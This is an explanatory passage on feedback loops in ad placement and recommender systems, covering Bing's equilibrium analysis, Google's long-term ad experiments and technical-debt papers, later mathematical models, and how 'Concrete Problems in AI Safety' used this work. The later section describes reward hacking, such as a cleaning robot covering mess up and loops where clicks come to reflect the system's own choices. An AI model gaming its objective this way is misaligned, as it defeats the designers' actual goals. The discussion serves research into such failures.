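The method also assumes that advertisers eventually learn exactly how many clicks each bid brings and at what cost. Bottou and colleagues did not believe this, but argued that the method remains sensible if the most active advertisers have found good bids by trial and error. *Advertiser Learning in Direct Advertising Markets* (Mela, Roos and Sousa, 2023) partly supports their argument with evidence from a different market, where advertisers buy space on web sites at fixed rates. These advertisers tried many sites before settling on a favoured few, and spent considerable sums on sites they later abandoned. The median advertiser expected a click-through rate of 0.177% at a new site, about four times the true median.

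Advertisers in that market eventually settle, but they start out badly informed. If the same is true in search advertising, a new advertiser's bid reflects its optimism as much as the value of a click. The bid will also drift as the advertiser learns, even if the search engine changes nothing, so data from this period do not come from an equilibrium.

### How a small change moves the bids

Once the engineers have a value for each active advertiser, they can work out how its bid responds to a small change in *θ*. The equilibrium condition has to hold both before and after the change. Let *G* = *V* × *Y*′ − *Z*′. The change in *θ* pushes *G* away from zero, and the bid must move just far enough to bring it back:

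(rate of change of *G* with *θ*) × d*θ* + (rate of change of *G* with *b*) × d*b* = 0

Solving this gives d*b*. The total effect on any quantity of interest, such as revenue, is then the direct effect of d*θ* plus the effect of d*b*. The earlier estimates include only the direct effect.

A hypothetical case with one advertiser shows how much advertisers' reactions can matter. Suppose that a bid of *b* dollars brings 100 × *b* clicks a day, that each click costs *θ* × *b* dollars, and that *θ* is 0.5. A click is worth $1 to the advertiser, so its net gain is 100*b* − 50*b*², which is largest at a bid of $1. At that bid, the advertiser gets 100 clicks and pays $50. The search engine then raises *θ* by 1%, to 0.505. If the bid stayed the same, revenue would rise by 50 cents. But the advertiser's best bid is now 99 cents, which brings 99 clicks at 50 cents each, so revenue falls by 50 cents,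 to $49.50.

Each advertiser has one such equation, and the engineers have to solve them together because each advertiser's bid affects the others' clicks and costs. The solution holds the bids of inactive advertisers fixed, so it leaves out those who would start bidding if the new settings suited them.

Advertisers don't always respond strongly enough to make a price rise unprofitable. The August 2024 ruling in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quoted in Israel's slides for the case, found that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" for its text ads. The finding covers prices and profits, not how bids responded. But it is a reason to monitor advertiser surplus directly rather than rely on falling revenue as a warning, at least where advertisers have few other places to advertise.

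The study used Bing's traffic to test its methods for immediate effects, but not the equilibrium method, which it presented only through equations and caveats. Bottou and colleagues acknowledged that the programme had "not yet been fully realized". They also warned that the equations can come close to having no unique solution, for example when some advertisers can't find a bid with a satisfactory return. What those advertisers do next depends on factors the model leaves out.

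The toy model of popularity from the section on music charts shows why such cases matter for runaway feedback. In it, ad B is 1.25 times as likely as ad A to be clicked when shown, and an exponent *k* sets how strongly the system rewards popularity. The shares balance when the ratio of B's clicks to A's equals 1.25 times that ratio raised to the power *k*. If the two ads were equally good, they would balance at 50% each.

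| Exponent *k* | B's share at the balance point | What happens to B from a start at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | Rises to 61% |
| 0.9 | 90% | Rises to 90% |
| 1 | None exists | Rises towards 100% |
| 2 | 44.4% | Rises towards 100% |

With *k* = 0.5, analyzing the balance point gives the right answer. As *k* approaches 1, the same difference in quality moves the balance point further, and at 1 the equation has no solution. With *k* = 2, the calculation implies that improving B lowers its share from 50% to 44.4%, but B actually takes over, because the shares move away from the balance point after any disturbance.

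A method that follows small movements of an equilibrium therefore suits loops that correct themselves, such as an advertiser lowering its bid after a price rise. It can't predict which of two ads will win out in a runaway loop. Once the losing ad stops appearing, the log has no data for estimating its slopes. Later theorists studied more generally when predictions that influence their own outcomes stabilize.

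The quasi-static condition is also hard to meet in practice, because the search engine has to wait for advertisers to adjust before changing anything else, and teams at Bing kept changing the ad system.

### Measuring what users learn about ads

Bottou and colleagues thought the equilibrium method could be extended to users, given careful experiments on how people respond to changes in ad quality. Others had already suspected that such responses mattered. A 2009 blog post, *ad fatigue and relevance*, summarised a workshop paper by the same author. The paper argued that if bad ads make people look at ads less in future, auctions should favour relevant ads and charge bad ones more for the damage. The post acknowledged that the paper showed only that ad fatigue could matter, and that someone still had to measure it.

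*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), from Google's search ads group, shows why running an A/B test for longer is not enough to measure how users adapt to ads. After three months of extra ads, the test group's clicks differ from the control group's both because its pages contain more ads today and because its users have had three months to get used to them. The first effect is often much larger than the second, and it shifts with the season and with other changes to the system. The group found it basically impossible to remove these shifts by statistical modelling.

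The researchers instead added a step to the experiment. After the test, they showed both groups identical pages during what they called a post-period, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned during the test.

A post-period gives no results until the test is over, so the team added a second experiment that ran alongside the first. Each day, this experiment showed the new version to a fresh random set of users, who had seen the ordinary version on almost all previous days. (Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in their browsers.) On any day, these users and the long-term test group saw the same version, but only the long-term group had seen it for weeks. Comparing the two groups measures users' learning while the test is still running.

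Hohnhold and colleagues plotted this difference for ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. Each group's willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, roughly along an exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten. Google's engineers called a fall in willingness to click "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

Short tests mislead because users' learning follows an exponential curve of this kind. In a hypothetical case, the learning has a time constant of 30 days, and extra ads raise clicks per page by 5% at once but eventually make users 6% less willing to click. After a week, about a fifth of the drop in willingness has occurred, and clicks are still up almost 4%. After three months, 95% of it has occurred, and clicks are down about 1%.

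These curves are evidence that the user loop at Google corrected itself over the range of changes tested, as the equilibrium method requires. They are averages over whole groups and measure willingness to click on ads, so they don't show whether some users stopped using the search engine.

The conference paper behind the post, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that what people learned depended on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked. It measured quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. This finding supports the Bing engineers' choice of relevance ratings as a stand-in for users' satisfaction. Hohnhold and colleagues also built a model that predicts the long-run change in clicking from quantities available in a short test. With such a model, an engineer can weigh a 2% gain in revenue against a 1% loss in relevance.

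The model was based on few observations because each one was a separate study that usually took about three months. Several studies tested similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is, so the group chose simple models that people could interpret. The model worked for a fairly large class of ad changes, but the group found the effects of page design changes much harder to predict.

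The results could also have reflected some peculiarity of cookies that survive for months. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this unlikely because they saw no reason why ad quality would predict such a bias. They also checked that larger changes produced larger effects, and ran comparisons in which no effect should appear.

Google acted on these studies. In 2011 it changed its auction's ranking formula to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Google reported that the cut was good for both users and the business, although a short test might have made more ads look better.

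How long users take to react varies between services. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) describes an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, that varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have suggested. A company that copied Google's three-month studies without checking when its own users' behaviour levelled off could therefore end its experiments too early.

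None of these experiments measures the advertiser loop. Hohnhold and colleagues pointed out that assigning users to groups can't capture how advertisers react, since the same advertisers bid for both groups' attention.

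## Feedback loops as technical debt at Google, 2014 and 2015

The Bing engineers and Google's ads group measured feedback loops they already knew about. Other engineers at Google worried about loops that a model's builders might never notice, and treated them as a cost of maintaining software. *Machine Learning*, a workshop paper by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014), listed hidden feedback loops among the reasons learning systems are quick to build and expensive to maintain. Sculley and colleagues published a longer version in 2015. The meaning of "hidden" changed between the two papers, which affects which remedies can work.

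### Debt that does not show in the code

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992. Shortcuts let a team finish its software sooner but make every later change take longer, and this extra work is like interest on a loan. The team can repay the loan by tidying the code, testing it better and deleting unused code. A shortcut that saves ten working days and adds half a day to each later change saves time overall if the team makes fewer than twenty changes, so taking on debt can be the right decision. Sculley and colleagues were most concerned about debt that a team doesn't know it has, because the extra work grows while nobody repays the loan.

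Programmers usually limit such costs by dividing software into modules with strict boundaries. A module's owners can then rewrite its code without telling anyone, as long as its outputs keep their agreed form and meaning. Sculley and colleagues explained that machine learning weakens these boundaries because people use it where they can't write the desired behaviour as rules, so the behaviour comes from data instead. They summarised the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

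Suppose a click model takes a relevance score from another team's system, and the score is twice as high as it should be. The click model learns to give the score half the weight, so its estimates are accurate. If the other team then corrects the score, the click model's estimates become wrong, although nobody has changed its code. Testing the two programs separately could miss the problem because it lies in the connection between them. Sculley and colleagues therefore described this kind of debt as belonging to the whole system.

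Feedback loops add what the 2015 paper calls analysis debt, meaning engineers can't easily predict how a new model will behave before releasing it. Loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, for instance because engineers update the model infrequently.

### An input that remembers last week

The 2014 paper describes a system that predicts clicks on news headlines. Its predictions affect the clicks it later trains on. Sculley and colleagues regarded this loop as an obvious problem that researchers would naturally study. The hidden loop comes from one of the model's inputs, a count of how many headlines the user clicked in the past week. If engineers improve the model, people click more headlines, but the count takes a week to fully reflect this. The higher counts then change the predictions, and so what people see and click. If the model also retrains, it learns a new weight for the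 count, and the system can keep changing for much longer than a week.

Invented numbers show how this misleads a test. Suppose the site shows more headlines to users whom the model expects to click often, so that every click in one week leads to 0.2 extra clicks in the next. If a user clicks *c* headlines this week, next week's clicks are

*c*′ = 8 + 0.2*c*

Clicks settle at 10 a week, since 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10. A better model then raises the 8 to 9. In its first week, the previous week's count is still the old model's 10, so users click 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 11 headlines. In the second week they click 9 + 0.2 × 11 = 11.2, then 11.24, and eventually 11.25. A one-week test measures a gain of 1 click a week, but the lasting gain is 1.25.

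The table shows what happens to an improvement that adds one click in its first week. The test misses a fifth of the gain in this case, and more if the system relies more heavily on the count.

| Extra clicks next week from each click this week | Gain in the first week | Lasting gain | Weeks until users show 90% of the lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 11 |

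If each click led to one full extra click the next week, clicks would rise every week and never level off.

Retraining can push the error the other way. If the updated model relies less on the count and the 0.2 falls to 0.15, clicks settle at 9/0.85, or about 10.6, below the 11 measured in the test.

In this example, the system's record of the users changes but their habits don't, whereas in Google's long-term ad studies the users themselves learned to notice or ignore ads. Suppose the site ends a long test and shows everyone the old model's pages again, as in the post-period of the ad studies. In the next week, the former test users click 8 + 0.2 × 11.25 = 10.25 headlines and the others click 10, only because the former test users start with higher counts. An analyst could easily mistake this difference for something the users have learned.

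### From one model to two systems

The 2015 paper leaves out the weekly count. It contrasts direct loops, such as a click model influencing its own training data, with hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. In one of its examples, one system selects the products on a web page and another selects related reviews. Suppose 100 visitors click 10 products and 4 reviews. After an improvement to the review system, they click 6 reviews but only 9 products. The product team sees a 10% fall in clicks although it changed nothing. Its model retrains on the lower figure and selects different products, which changes the clicks on reviews.

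The other example involves two investment companies, each with its own model for predicting share prices. An improvement or a bug in one company's model can change what the other company bids and buys, even though the models are separate.

In the 2014 paper's headline example, the loop stayed within one system and was hidden because its effects came too late for a quick experiment to detect. In the 2015 paper, the loop was hidden because it ran through another system that somebody else might own. The two accounts overlap, since the 2014 paper also gave an example in which two components affect each other. But the weekly count in the headline example fits neither of the 2015 categories well, because it involves no second system and alters the inputs to the model's predictions as well as the choice of training data.

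Engineers who find a delayed loop can run a longer test or drop the input, but neither fix is available when the loop runs through a rival company's model. The Bing study's structural equations help explain the difference. A weekly count would be one more known equation, with a time lag. A second system, such as the rival's model, is an equation the engineers have not written down, so its reactions look like user behaviour, and calculations based on old logs go wrong when that system changes.

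### Undeclared consumers

Sometimes a second system uses the model's output directly without the model's owners knowing. Sculley and colleagues called such a system an undeclared consumer. This happens easily when a team writes its predictions to shared files or logs, because engineers with deadlines use the most convenient signal. The owners may then damage another product by improving their own model, and they may hesitate to change it once they discover how many other programs depend on it.

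An undeclared consumer can also create a feedback loop. In the 2014 paper's example, a separate component that sets the font size of each headline starts using the click model's estimates. Larger headlines attract more clicks, more clicks raise the estimates, and higher estimates make the headlines larger. Sculley and colleagues imagined that this could make all the headlines grow endlessly.

Whether that happens depends on how strongly people respond to size, which plays the role of the exponent *k* in the toy model of popularity. Suppose the component makes the type size proportional to the estimated click rate. If doubling the size raises clicks by 41%, *k* is 0.5 and a headline's accidental lead fades. If doubling the size more than doubles clicks, *k* is above 1 and the leading headline grows until it fills the available space. This can happen even when both teams' code works as intended.

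### The advice and its limits

In 2014, Sculley and colleagues advised looking for loops like the weekly count and removing them wherever feasible. Dropping the count would make the headline model somewhat less accurate, but a one-week test would then measure the lasting effect. For direct loops, they recommended using some randomisation or isolating part of the data from the model's influence.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) recommends access restrictions and formal service agreements, which oblige other teams to declare their use of a model. Its discussion of hidden loops offers no remedy. If two investment companies' models influence each other through the market, one company can randomise its own trades, but the other's model will still respond to them.

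Monitoring is the more general defence. One check compares the predicted labels with the observed ones. If a click model predicts clicks on 5% of the day's displays and users click on 3%, something has changed. Sculley and colleagues acknowledged that a useless model could pass this check by always predicting the overall average. A self-confirming loop can pass it too. In the first section's example of two equal ads, a click model that ignores position predicts 8% for the upper ad and 4% for the lower one, which matches the click rates in the log.

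Another check is an action limit, which caps what the system may do and triggers an alert when the system reaches the cap. A limit on type size would stop the runaway headlines. But the limits have to be wide enough to avoid false alarms, so they would miss clicks drifting from 10 to 11.25. Sculley and colleagues also favoured automatic responses, because the outside world can change faster than people respond to alerts.

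Neither paper measured a feedback loop. The examples are hypothetical, with no figures for how often such loops occurred at Google, how large their effects were or how much engineering time they took. The only loss the 2015 paper puts a dollar figure on is the $465 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015) accurately describes the 2014 work as a position paper, and the 2015 acknowledgements credit the "accumulated folk wisdom" of colleagues. The papers are good evidence that experienced engineers thought hidden loops were a real problem, but not of how common the problem was.

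Sculley and colleagues conceded that technical debt has no strict metric. They suggested that teams instead ask themselves questions such as how precisely they can measure the effect of a change and whether improving one model makes others worse.

### Whether a loop is a debt

Some practitioners rejected the metaphor. Laszlo (2022), in *Article Review*, writing for a machine learning consultancy, defined technical debt as a calculated risk that a team can reduce later, and argued that feedback loops do not qualify. Systems that learn from people's behaviour are meant to be part of a loop, and inputs that accumulate over time, such as a weekly count, naturally lag. Laszlo called this "essential complexity", which comes with the task, as opposed to accidental complexity, which comes from how people built the software. On this view undeclared consumers are not debt either, because a company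 of ordinary size can give both models to one team and evaluate them together, though Laszlo granted that Google might be too large for that.

The objection is right about direct loops, since a click model has to learn from clicks on what it showed. It is also right about the two investment companies, neither of which took on a debt. The weekly count is different because a team chooses to include it and gains some accuracy at once, but every later experiment then has to last two weeks instead of one, or eleven weeks if the system depends heavily on the count. The team can also repay the debt by removing the input. This meets Laszlo's own definition of debt if the team knew about the loop when it added the count. Otherwise the team never calculated the risk, and "debt" is a loose term for it, though the experiments take just as long.

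Laszlo thought the important question was how quickly a team can swap one input for another and evaluate the new model, but the feedback loop slows that evaluation. Laszlo recommended A/B tests for models trained on the behaviour they influence, but a delayed loop distorts those tests.

### House prices that confirm the forecast

Researchers later replaced the illustrations with models they could simulate and prove things about. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, used a system that predicts house prices. If buyers and sellers see the prediction and agree on a price close to it, the sale becomes training data, and the model learns partly from its own predictions.

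*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) presents a general theory of this process and tests it in simulations. Each simulation starts with 2,000 artificial items, each with ten features and a value to predict. In one version, a linear model trains on part of the data before the remaining items arrive one at a time. The model predicts each item's value, a new record replaces the oldest one, and the model retrains at regular intervals.

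Two settings control the feedback. Usage, *p*, is the probability that the new record contains a user's response to the prediction instead of the item's original value. The second, *s*, sets how widely the responses scatter around the prediction, relative to the model's recent errors. Veprikov and colleagues called *s* adherence, although a larger *s* means users follow the prediction less closely.

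A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, shows what to expect. Let *v* be the variance of the model's errors, and let it start at 1. If the model fits its data well, a fraction 1 − *p* of the new records scatter around the predictions with variance 1, and a fraction *p* scatter with variance *s* × *v*. The variance after the next round is therefore

*v*′ = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *s* × *v*

| Usage *p* | Scatter *s* | What the calculation predicts for *v* | What the simulated errors did |
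|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Falls to 0 | Shrank towards zero |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Settles at 0.99 | Stayed almost the same |
| 1 | 3 | Triples in every round | Kept spreading |

When *p* is 1 and *s* is 0, every buyer pays exactly what the model predicts, so the recorded error is zero. If buyers would have valued a house at $300,000 and the model predicts $330,000, the house sells for $330,000, and comparing predicted prices with observed ones doesn't reveal the overestimate. When the model retrains on its own predictions, it learns the same weights again, so its first mistakes become permanent.

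The main theorem covers a wider class of systems. Let *f*ₜ(*x*) be the probability density of the errors after *t* steps. For errors that are single numbers, the theorem assumes that there are a fixed function *g* with a finite total area and a sequence of numbers *ψ*ₜ such that, for every *x* and *t*,

*f*ₜ(*x*) ≤ *ψ*ₜ × |*g*(*ψ*ₜ*x*)|

The right-hand side is a fixed curve rescaled by *ψ*ₜ. It gets taller and narrower as *ψ*ₜ grows, and flatter and wider as *ψ*ₜ shrinks. The density of the errors has to stay beneath this curve. If *ψ*ₜ grows without limit, the errors concentrate at zero. If *ψ*ₜ falls to zero, the errors spread out so thinly that any fixed range eventually contains almost none of them.

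An engineer can't tell from a system's design which of these will happen, because the condition depends on how the errors behave over time. Veprikov and colleagues estimated *ψ*ₜ from the height of the error density at zero as the simulation ran. They also proved that if the errors only change scale and the same procedure applies at every step, *ψ*ₜ must have the form *a*ᵗ, so its long-run behavior can be predicted from a short record.

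The headline example has a similar regularity. Each week's extra gain is a fifth of the previous week's, so two weeks of data are enough to calculate the lasting gain if that ratio stays constant. In the simulations, the regular pattern appeared when the procedure stayed the same and the errors were growing. The pattern did not hold in the version with a moving window of recent records, where the proportion of recycled data changed during the run.

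Veprikov and colleagues called the shrinking case a positive feedback loop and the growing case a negative one. Engineers normally use these terms the other way round, which can mislead people who read both literatures.

Veprikov and colleagues tested two artificial datasets and three linear regression models, and acknowledged that real users don't follow predictions with a fixed probability. They also reported that for most settings the errors tended towards one of the two extremes. The simplified calculation gives some reason for caution about this, because if *p* and *s* are both 0.5, *v* falls but settles at 0.67. A decline during a simulation therefore doesn't show that the errors are heading for zero.

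*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) presents an economic model of the same kind of loop. Pricing algorithms come to underestimate their own errors, sellers rely on them too much, and sale prices can become entirely erratic compared with what buyers would have paid without the algorithm. The researchers checked the model's building blocks against data from Zillow, a property web site. This gives the model more empirical support than Google's examples had, although the researchers did not observe the loop itself.

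### Five places where a decision can re-enter

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sorted loops by the part of the system that a decision affects. They described a chain that starts with the choice of a person, then runs through that person's real characteristics, the recorded features, the outcome, the model and finally the decision. A loop exists if the decision changes something earlier in the chain. They reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops, many of them about fairness, and found that five types covered all the examples.

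| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example from the classification | Closest case in advertising or news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system next | Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them | Annoyed users leave a search engine |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | Users learn to ignore ads |
| Feature | The recorded facts that the model uses | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | The count of last week's clicks |
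| ML model | Which records the model learns from | A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to | The direct loop in a click model |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Larger type draws more clicks |

The last column, which is not part of the classification, shows that the weekly count fits naturally into this scheme but not into the 2015 division into direct and hidden loops. The scheme cannot classify the two-system loops described in 2015, because its chain contains only one decision-maker. The product team could describe the review system as part of its users' behaviour, and the review team could do the reverse, but neither description would cover the whole loop. Pagan and colleagues claimed only that their list was complete for the papers they reviewed. Researchers still use the classification, for example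 in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of work on predictions that change what they predict.

Pagan and colleagues also recommended asking whether a loop settles, and whether it settles somewhere desirable, before asking whether it is positive or negative. For example, the weekly count has positive feedback, because it enlarges a gain of 1 click to 1.25, but it still settles within weeks. Their remark that positive feedback always makes a linear system unstable is too strong, since the headline formula is linear and stable.

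They simulated each type of loop in a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to join whichever group was larger. The second group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature loop, the system judged users by how often they had clicked relevant recommendations, much as the headline model did with its weekly count. Both groups were equally interested in the content, but the initial records understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks made the records more accurate, and after 50,000 steps the bias had disappeared.

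This result complicates the 2014 advice to remove hidden loops wherever feasible. Freezing the click records would have made a short test easier to interpret, but the system would have kept underestimating the second group.

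## What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took from this work in 2016

Sculley and colleagues wrote for engineers who maintain software, while "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design of AI systems. It describes five problems, mostly using the example of a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase (negative side effects). A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may cover the mess up (reward hacking). People can't check every item the robot throws away (scalable oversight). The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or clean an office with harsh methods it learned on a factory floor (distributional shift).

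"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" favored practical problems with existing methods, on the grounds that discussions of superintelligent machines easily became speculative. Ad placement suited this approach, and it is the only example in the section on reward hacking from a commercial product in everyday use. The others involve the imaginary robot, games, and a circuit that simulated evolution had turned into a radio.

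### One body of work, two problems

Five of the paper's 170 references come from research on advertising, logged clicks and bandits. Amodei and colleagues cite four of them in the section on reward hacking, where they note that researchers had already studied one form of the problem as feedback loops, particularly in ad placement. These four are the Bing study, Google's 2014 paper on technical debt, Swaminathan and Joachims's paper on learning from logs, and *Taming the Monster* (2014), in which Agarwal and colleagues presented an algorithm for contextual bandits. The section on distributional shift cites the first three again, along with a conference talk, Bottou's *Two big challenges in machine learning* (2015).

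| Work | What it supports under reward hacking | What it supports under distributional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bottou and colleagues | Feedback loops, counterfactual learning, the larger-font example | Counterfactual reasoning |
| Sculley and colleagues (2014) | Feedback loops | Machine learning with contracts |
| Swaminathan and Joachims | Counterfactual learning | Counterfactual reasoning |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Contextual bandits | Not cited |
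| Bottou's talk | Not cited | Machine learning with contracts |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the Bing study in its sections on both reward hacking and distributional shift. The link is easy to miss because the first section cites the 2012 preprint and the second cites the 2013 journal version, which have separate entries in the reference list.

In its sentence on reward hacking, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes the work on feedback loops as based on counterfactual learning and contextual bandits. This description fits the Bing study, but Sculley and colleagues mostly advised engineers to remove hidden loops and monitor their systems. Swaminathan and Joachims tested their method on simulated users whose reactions never changed, so their experiments contained no feedback loop.

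Counterfactual reasoning has a different role under distributional shift. If engineers train a speech recogniser on clean recordings and people then use it in noisy places, the engineers need to know how it performs in conditions that differ from those in the recordings. Amodei and colleagues regarded this as a kind of counterfactual question. They were excited by recent work on such questions, including the Bing study, but thought much remained to be done before the methods would work in very complex settings.

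The same section describes importance weighting. If an input *x* has probability *p*₀(*x*) in the training data and *p*\*(*x*) in use, engineers can weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). As at Bing, the estimate becomes very imprecise when the two distributions differ greatly. The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs may change but the probability of each answer given an input does not. Amodei and colleagues called this assumption very strong and untestable, since engineers usually have few or no correct answers from the new setting. They credit the method to works on statistics and dataset shift, not to the ad engineers, though Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, the first name on one of those works from 2009, later co-wrote the Bing study.

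The corresponding assumption at Bing was that users respond to a given page in the same way whichever version of the ad system produced it. The Bing engineers were better placed than those working on the speech recogniser, because they had chosen the distribution of the random multipliers and so knew the probabilities in the ratio. They could also compare their estimates with clicks from live traffic.

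The Bing engineers treated feedback loops and counterfactual estimates as parts of the same problem. The old system's choices had shaped the log, so the engineers had to correct for those choices to predict what a new system would do. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" separated the two, treating the loop as a fault in a system's objective and the correction as a tool for coping with unfamiliar inputs. Its formal description of distributional shift has one distribution for training and another for use, and the model influences neither, but in an ad system the model helps produce the data it later receives.

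### Where the larger font came from

Amodei and colleagues describe a feedback loop as a component of the objective that can reinforce itself until it drowns out what the designer intended. In their example, an ad placement algorithm shows more popular ads in larger type, so "ads that saw a small transient burst of popularity are rocketed to permanent dominance". The designer wanted to use clicks to find the most useful ads, but the clicks come to reflect the type size the algorithm chose.

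In the toy model of popularity, a lead like this grows only if the exponent *k* is above 1, and it fades if *k* is below 1. The 2016 example therefore correctly describes strong feedback, but not every system that gives popular ads more prominence.

Amodei and colleagues cite the Bing study for this example, but it probably came from somewhere else. In Bottou and colleagues' description of ad placement, an ad's prominence depends on its position, and the slate in their eight equations consists only of the winning ads and their positions. When they introduce feedback, they discuss users' satisfaction, advertisers' bids and the training data. The closest match is a 2014 example by Sculley and colleagues, in which headlines keep growing because another component sets their type size from the click model's estimates. Since Amodei and colleagues cite both papers for feedback loops in the same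 section, they may have combined the type size in Google's example with the ads in the Bing study.

In Google's version of the example, the loop runs through a second component that the click model's owners may not know about. In the 2016 version, one algorithm both measures popularity and sets the type size, so its builders could find the loop by reading their own code. Google's headlines all grow together, which a reader would notice, whereas the 2016 loop favours one ad over the others, which looks much like an ad succeeding on its merits.

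Amodei and colleagues did not think that such loops did much harm in existing ad systems. Engineers could catch an "obviously broken" loop in testing, or replace the system when it gave bad results, and lose only some revenue for a while. They expected worse problems from more complex agents that act over longer periods. But they noted that these problems can require a lot of extra engineering and often go undetected inside a larger system. The earlier work supports this last point more than the claim that the loops did little harm, because the loops that worried Google's engineers were the ones that a short test would miss.

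### Two teams and a smaller font

Bottou's talk has its own example involving type size, but Amodei and colleagues cite the talk only for its discussion of contracts. According to ICML's page for the talk, *Two high stakes challenges in machine learning*, Bottou joined Facebook in 2015 after working at several research laboratories, including Microsoft's.

In the example, one team chooses which items a web page recommends. Its engineers know the research on bandits, so they include a small proportion of random recommendations to learn about them. Another team chooses the page's fonts and colours to emphasise what users will like. Its click model rates many of the random recommendations as poor, so the page shows them in smaller type.

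Suppose the usual recommendation gets clicks on 4% of displays, and a random alternative would get 5% in the same type size. The design team's model has data on many poor random recommendations, so it predicts that this one will be poor too and sets it in smaller type, which halves its click rate to 2.5%. The recommendation team concludes that the usual item is better. After seeing the same result for most alternatives, it decides there is little left to improve and explores less. When it tries new inputs to its click model, randomised tests show worse performance, and the team believes it got the model right the first time.

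This case is more troubling than the larger-font example because the loop undermines the randomisation meant to correct for it. The recommendation team has randomised properly and can record the right propensities, so importance weighting will accurately estimate how often users click the alternative in small type. But the team wants to know how often they would click it in normal type, and it can't estimate that from its log unless the log also records the type size and the size sometimes varies. Bottou rejected the obvious advice, that a manager should have paid more attention, because that kind of supervision does not scale to many teams.

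Bottou used the example to explain what goes wrong when engineers treat machine learning as an ordinary part of a program. Programmers can build large systems because each part has a contract that specifies what it does. A sorting routine, for instance, sorts any data it receives. A trained object recogniser may have a specified error rate below 1%, but that rate holds only for images like those in its test set. Bottou called this a weak contract. A learning algorithm is even harder to rely on, because its output depends on its training data, which depend on every other part of the system.

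The 2016 paper took up the point about trained models. Amodei and colleagues thought the most important weakness of existing systems was an unstated contract, under which the systems are guaranteed to perform well only if the data in use have the same distribution as the training data. This condition is hard to check and rarely holds. They wanted systems that work under weaker conditions, such as a match in only a few stated properties of the two distributions. Their discussion of contracts does not include the point about learning algorithms, which explains how feedback loops arise.

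Both works also favoured systems that recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Bottou proposed training models to handle as many distinct cases correctly as possible, instead of maximising average accuracy. In search, for example, a few queries are very common and a model soon has enough data on them, so each doubling of the data improves average accuracy less than the last. But the model can still learn the right answers to more and more distinct queries.

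### Is a feedback loop a case of Goodhart's law?

Amodei and colleagues list Goodhart's law and feedback loops as separate sources of reward hacking. But they add that a loop can be considered a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the correlation between the objective and the designer's goal breaks because the objective amplifies itself. Whether this is right depends on the version of the law. Their own explanation of the law requires strong optimisation, but the saying they quote from economics requires only that someone use the measure as a target.

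A hypothetical stock of 1,000 ads shows how selecting ads by clicks can help up to a point and then fail. The click rates of 990 honest ads are spread evenly between 1% and 7%, and everyone who clicks one finds what they wanted. The other ten ads are deceptive. They get clicks on 10% of displays, but nobody who clicks finds anything useful. If the system shows all the ads equally often, about 4.0% of displays lead to a useful click. If it keeps only the half with the highest click rates, the figure rises to 5.4%, but if it keeps only the top ten, the figure falls to zero.

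A feedback loop can distort the measure even if no program has optimised anything. Suppose a site randomly chooses which of two equally good ads to print in larger type. A click model that ignores type size will rate that ad higher. If the site later uses those ratings to choose the type size, the error will sustain itself.

Another example in Bottou's talk shows that correcting for prominence may not be enough. A click model multiplies an item's appeal by a fixed factor for its position, as in Richardson and colleagues' formula. But the real effect of position varies with the kind of search. The factors for the two positions are 0.8 and 0.2 in one kind of search and 0.6 and 0.4 in another, and the model uses a single compromise for both. The table assumes a compromise of 0.7 and 0.3, and an appeal of 12% for the better item and 10% for the other. The model estimates an item's appeal by dividing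 its click rate by the compromise factor for its position.

| Real position factors | Item on top | Estimate for the better item | Estimate for the other item | What the system does after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Better | 13.7% | 6.7% | Keeps the order |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Other | 8.0% | 11.4% | Keeps the order |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Better | 10.3% | 13.3% | Swaps the items |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Other | 16.0% | 8.6% | Swaps the items |

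For the first kind of search, whichever item starts on top stays there. If that is the worse one, the page gets about 10% fewer clicks than it could. For the second kind, the items change places every time the model retrains, which loses about 2% of clicks on average. In both cases, the system only sorts two items by its best estimate of their appeal.

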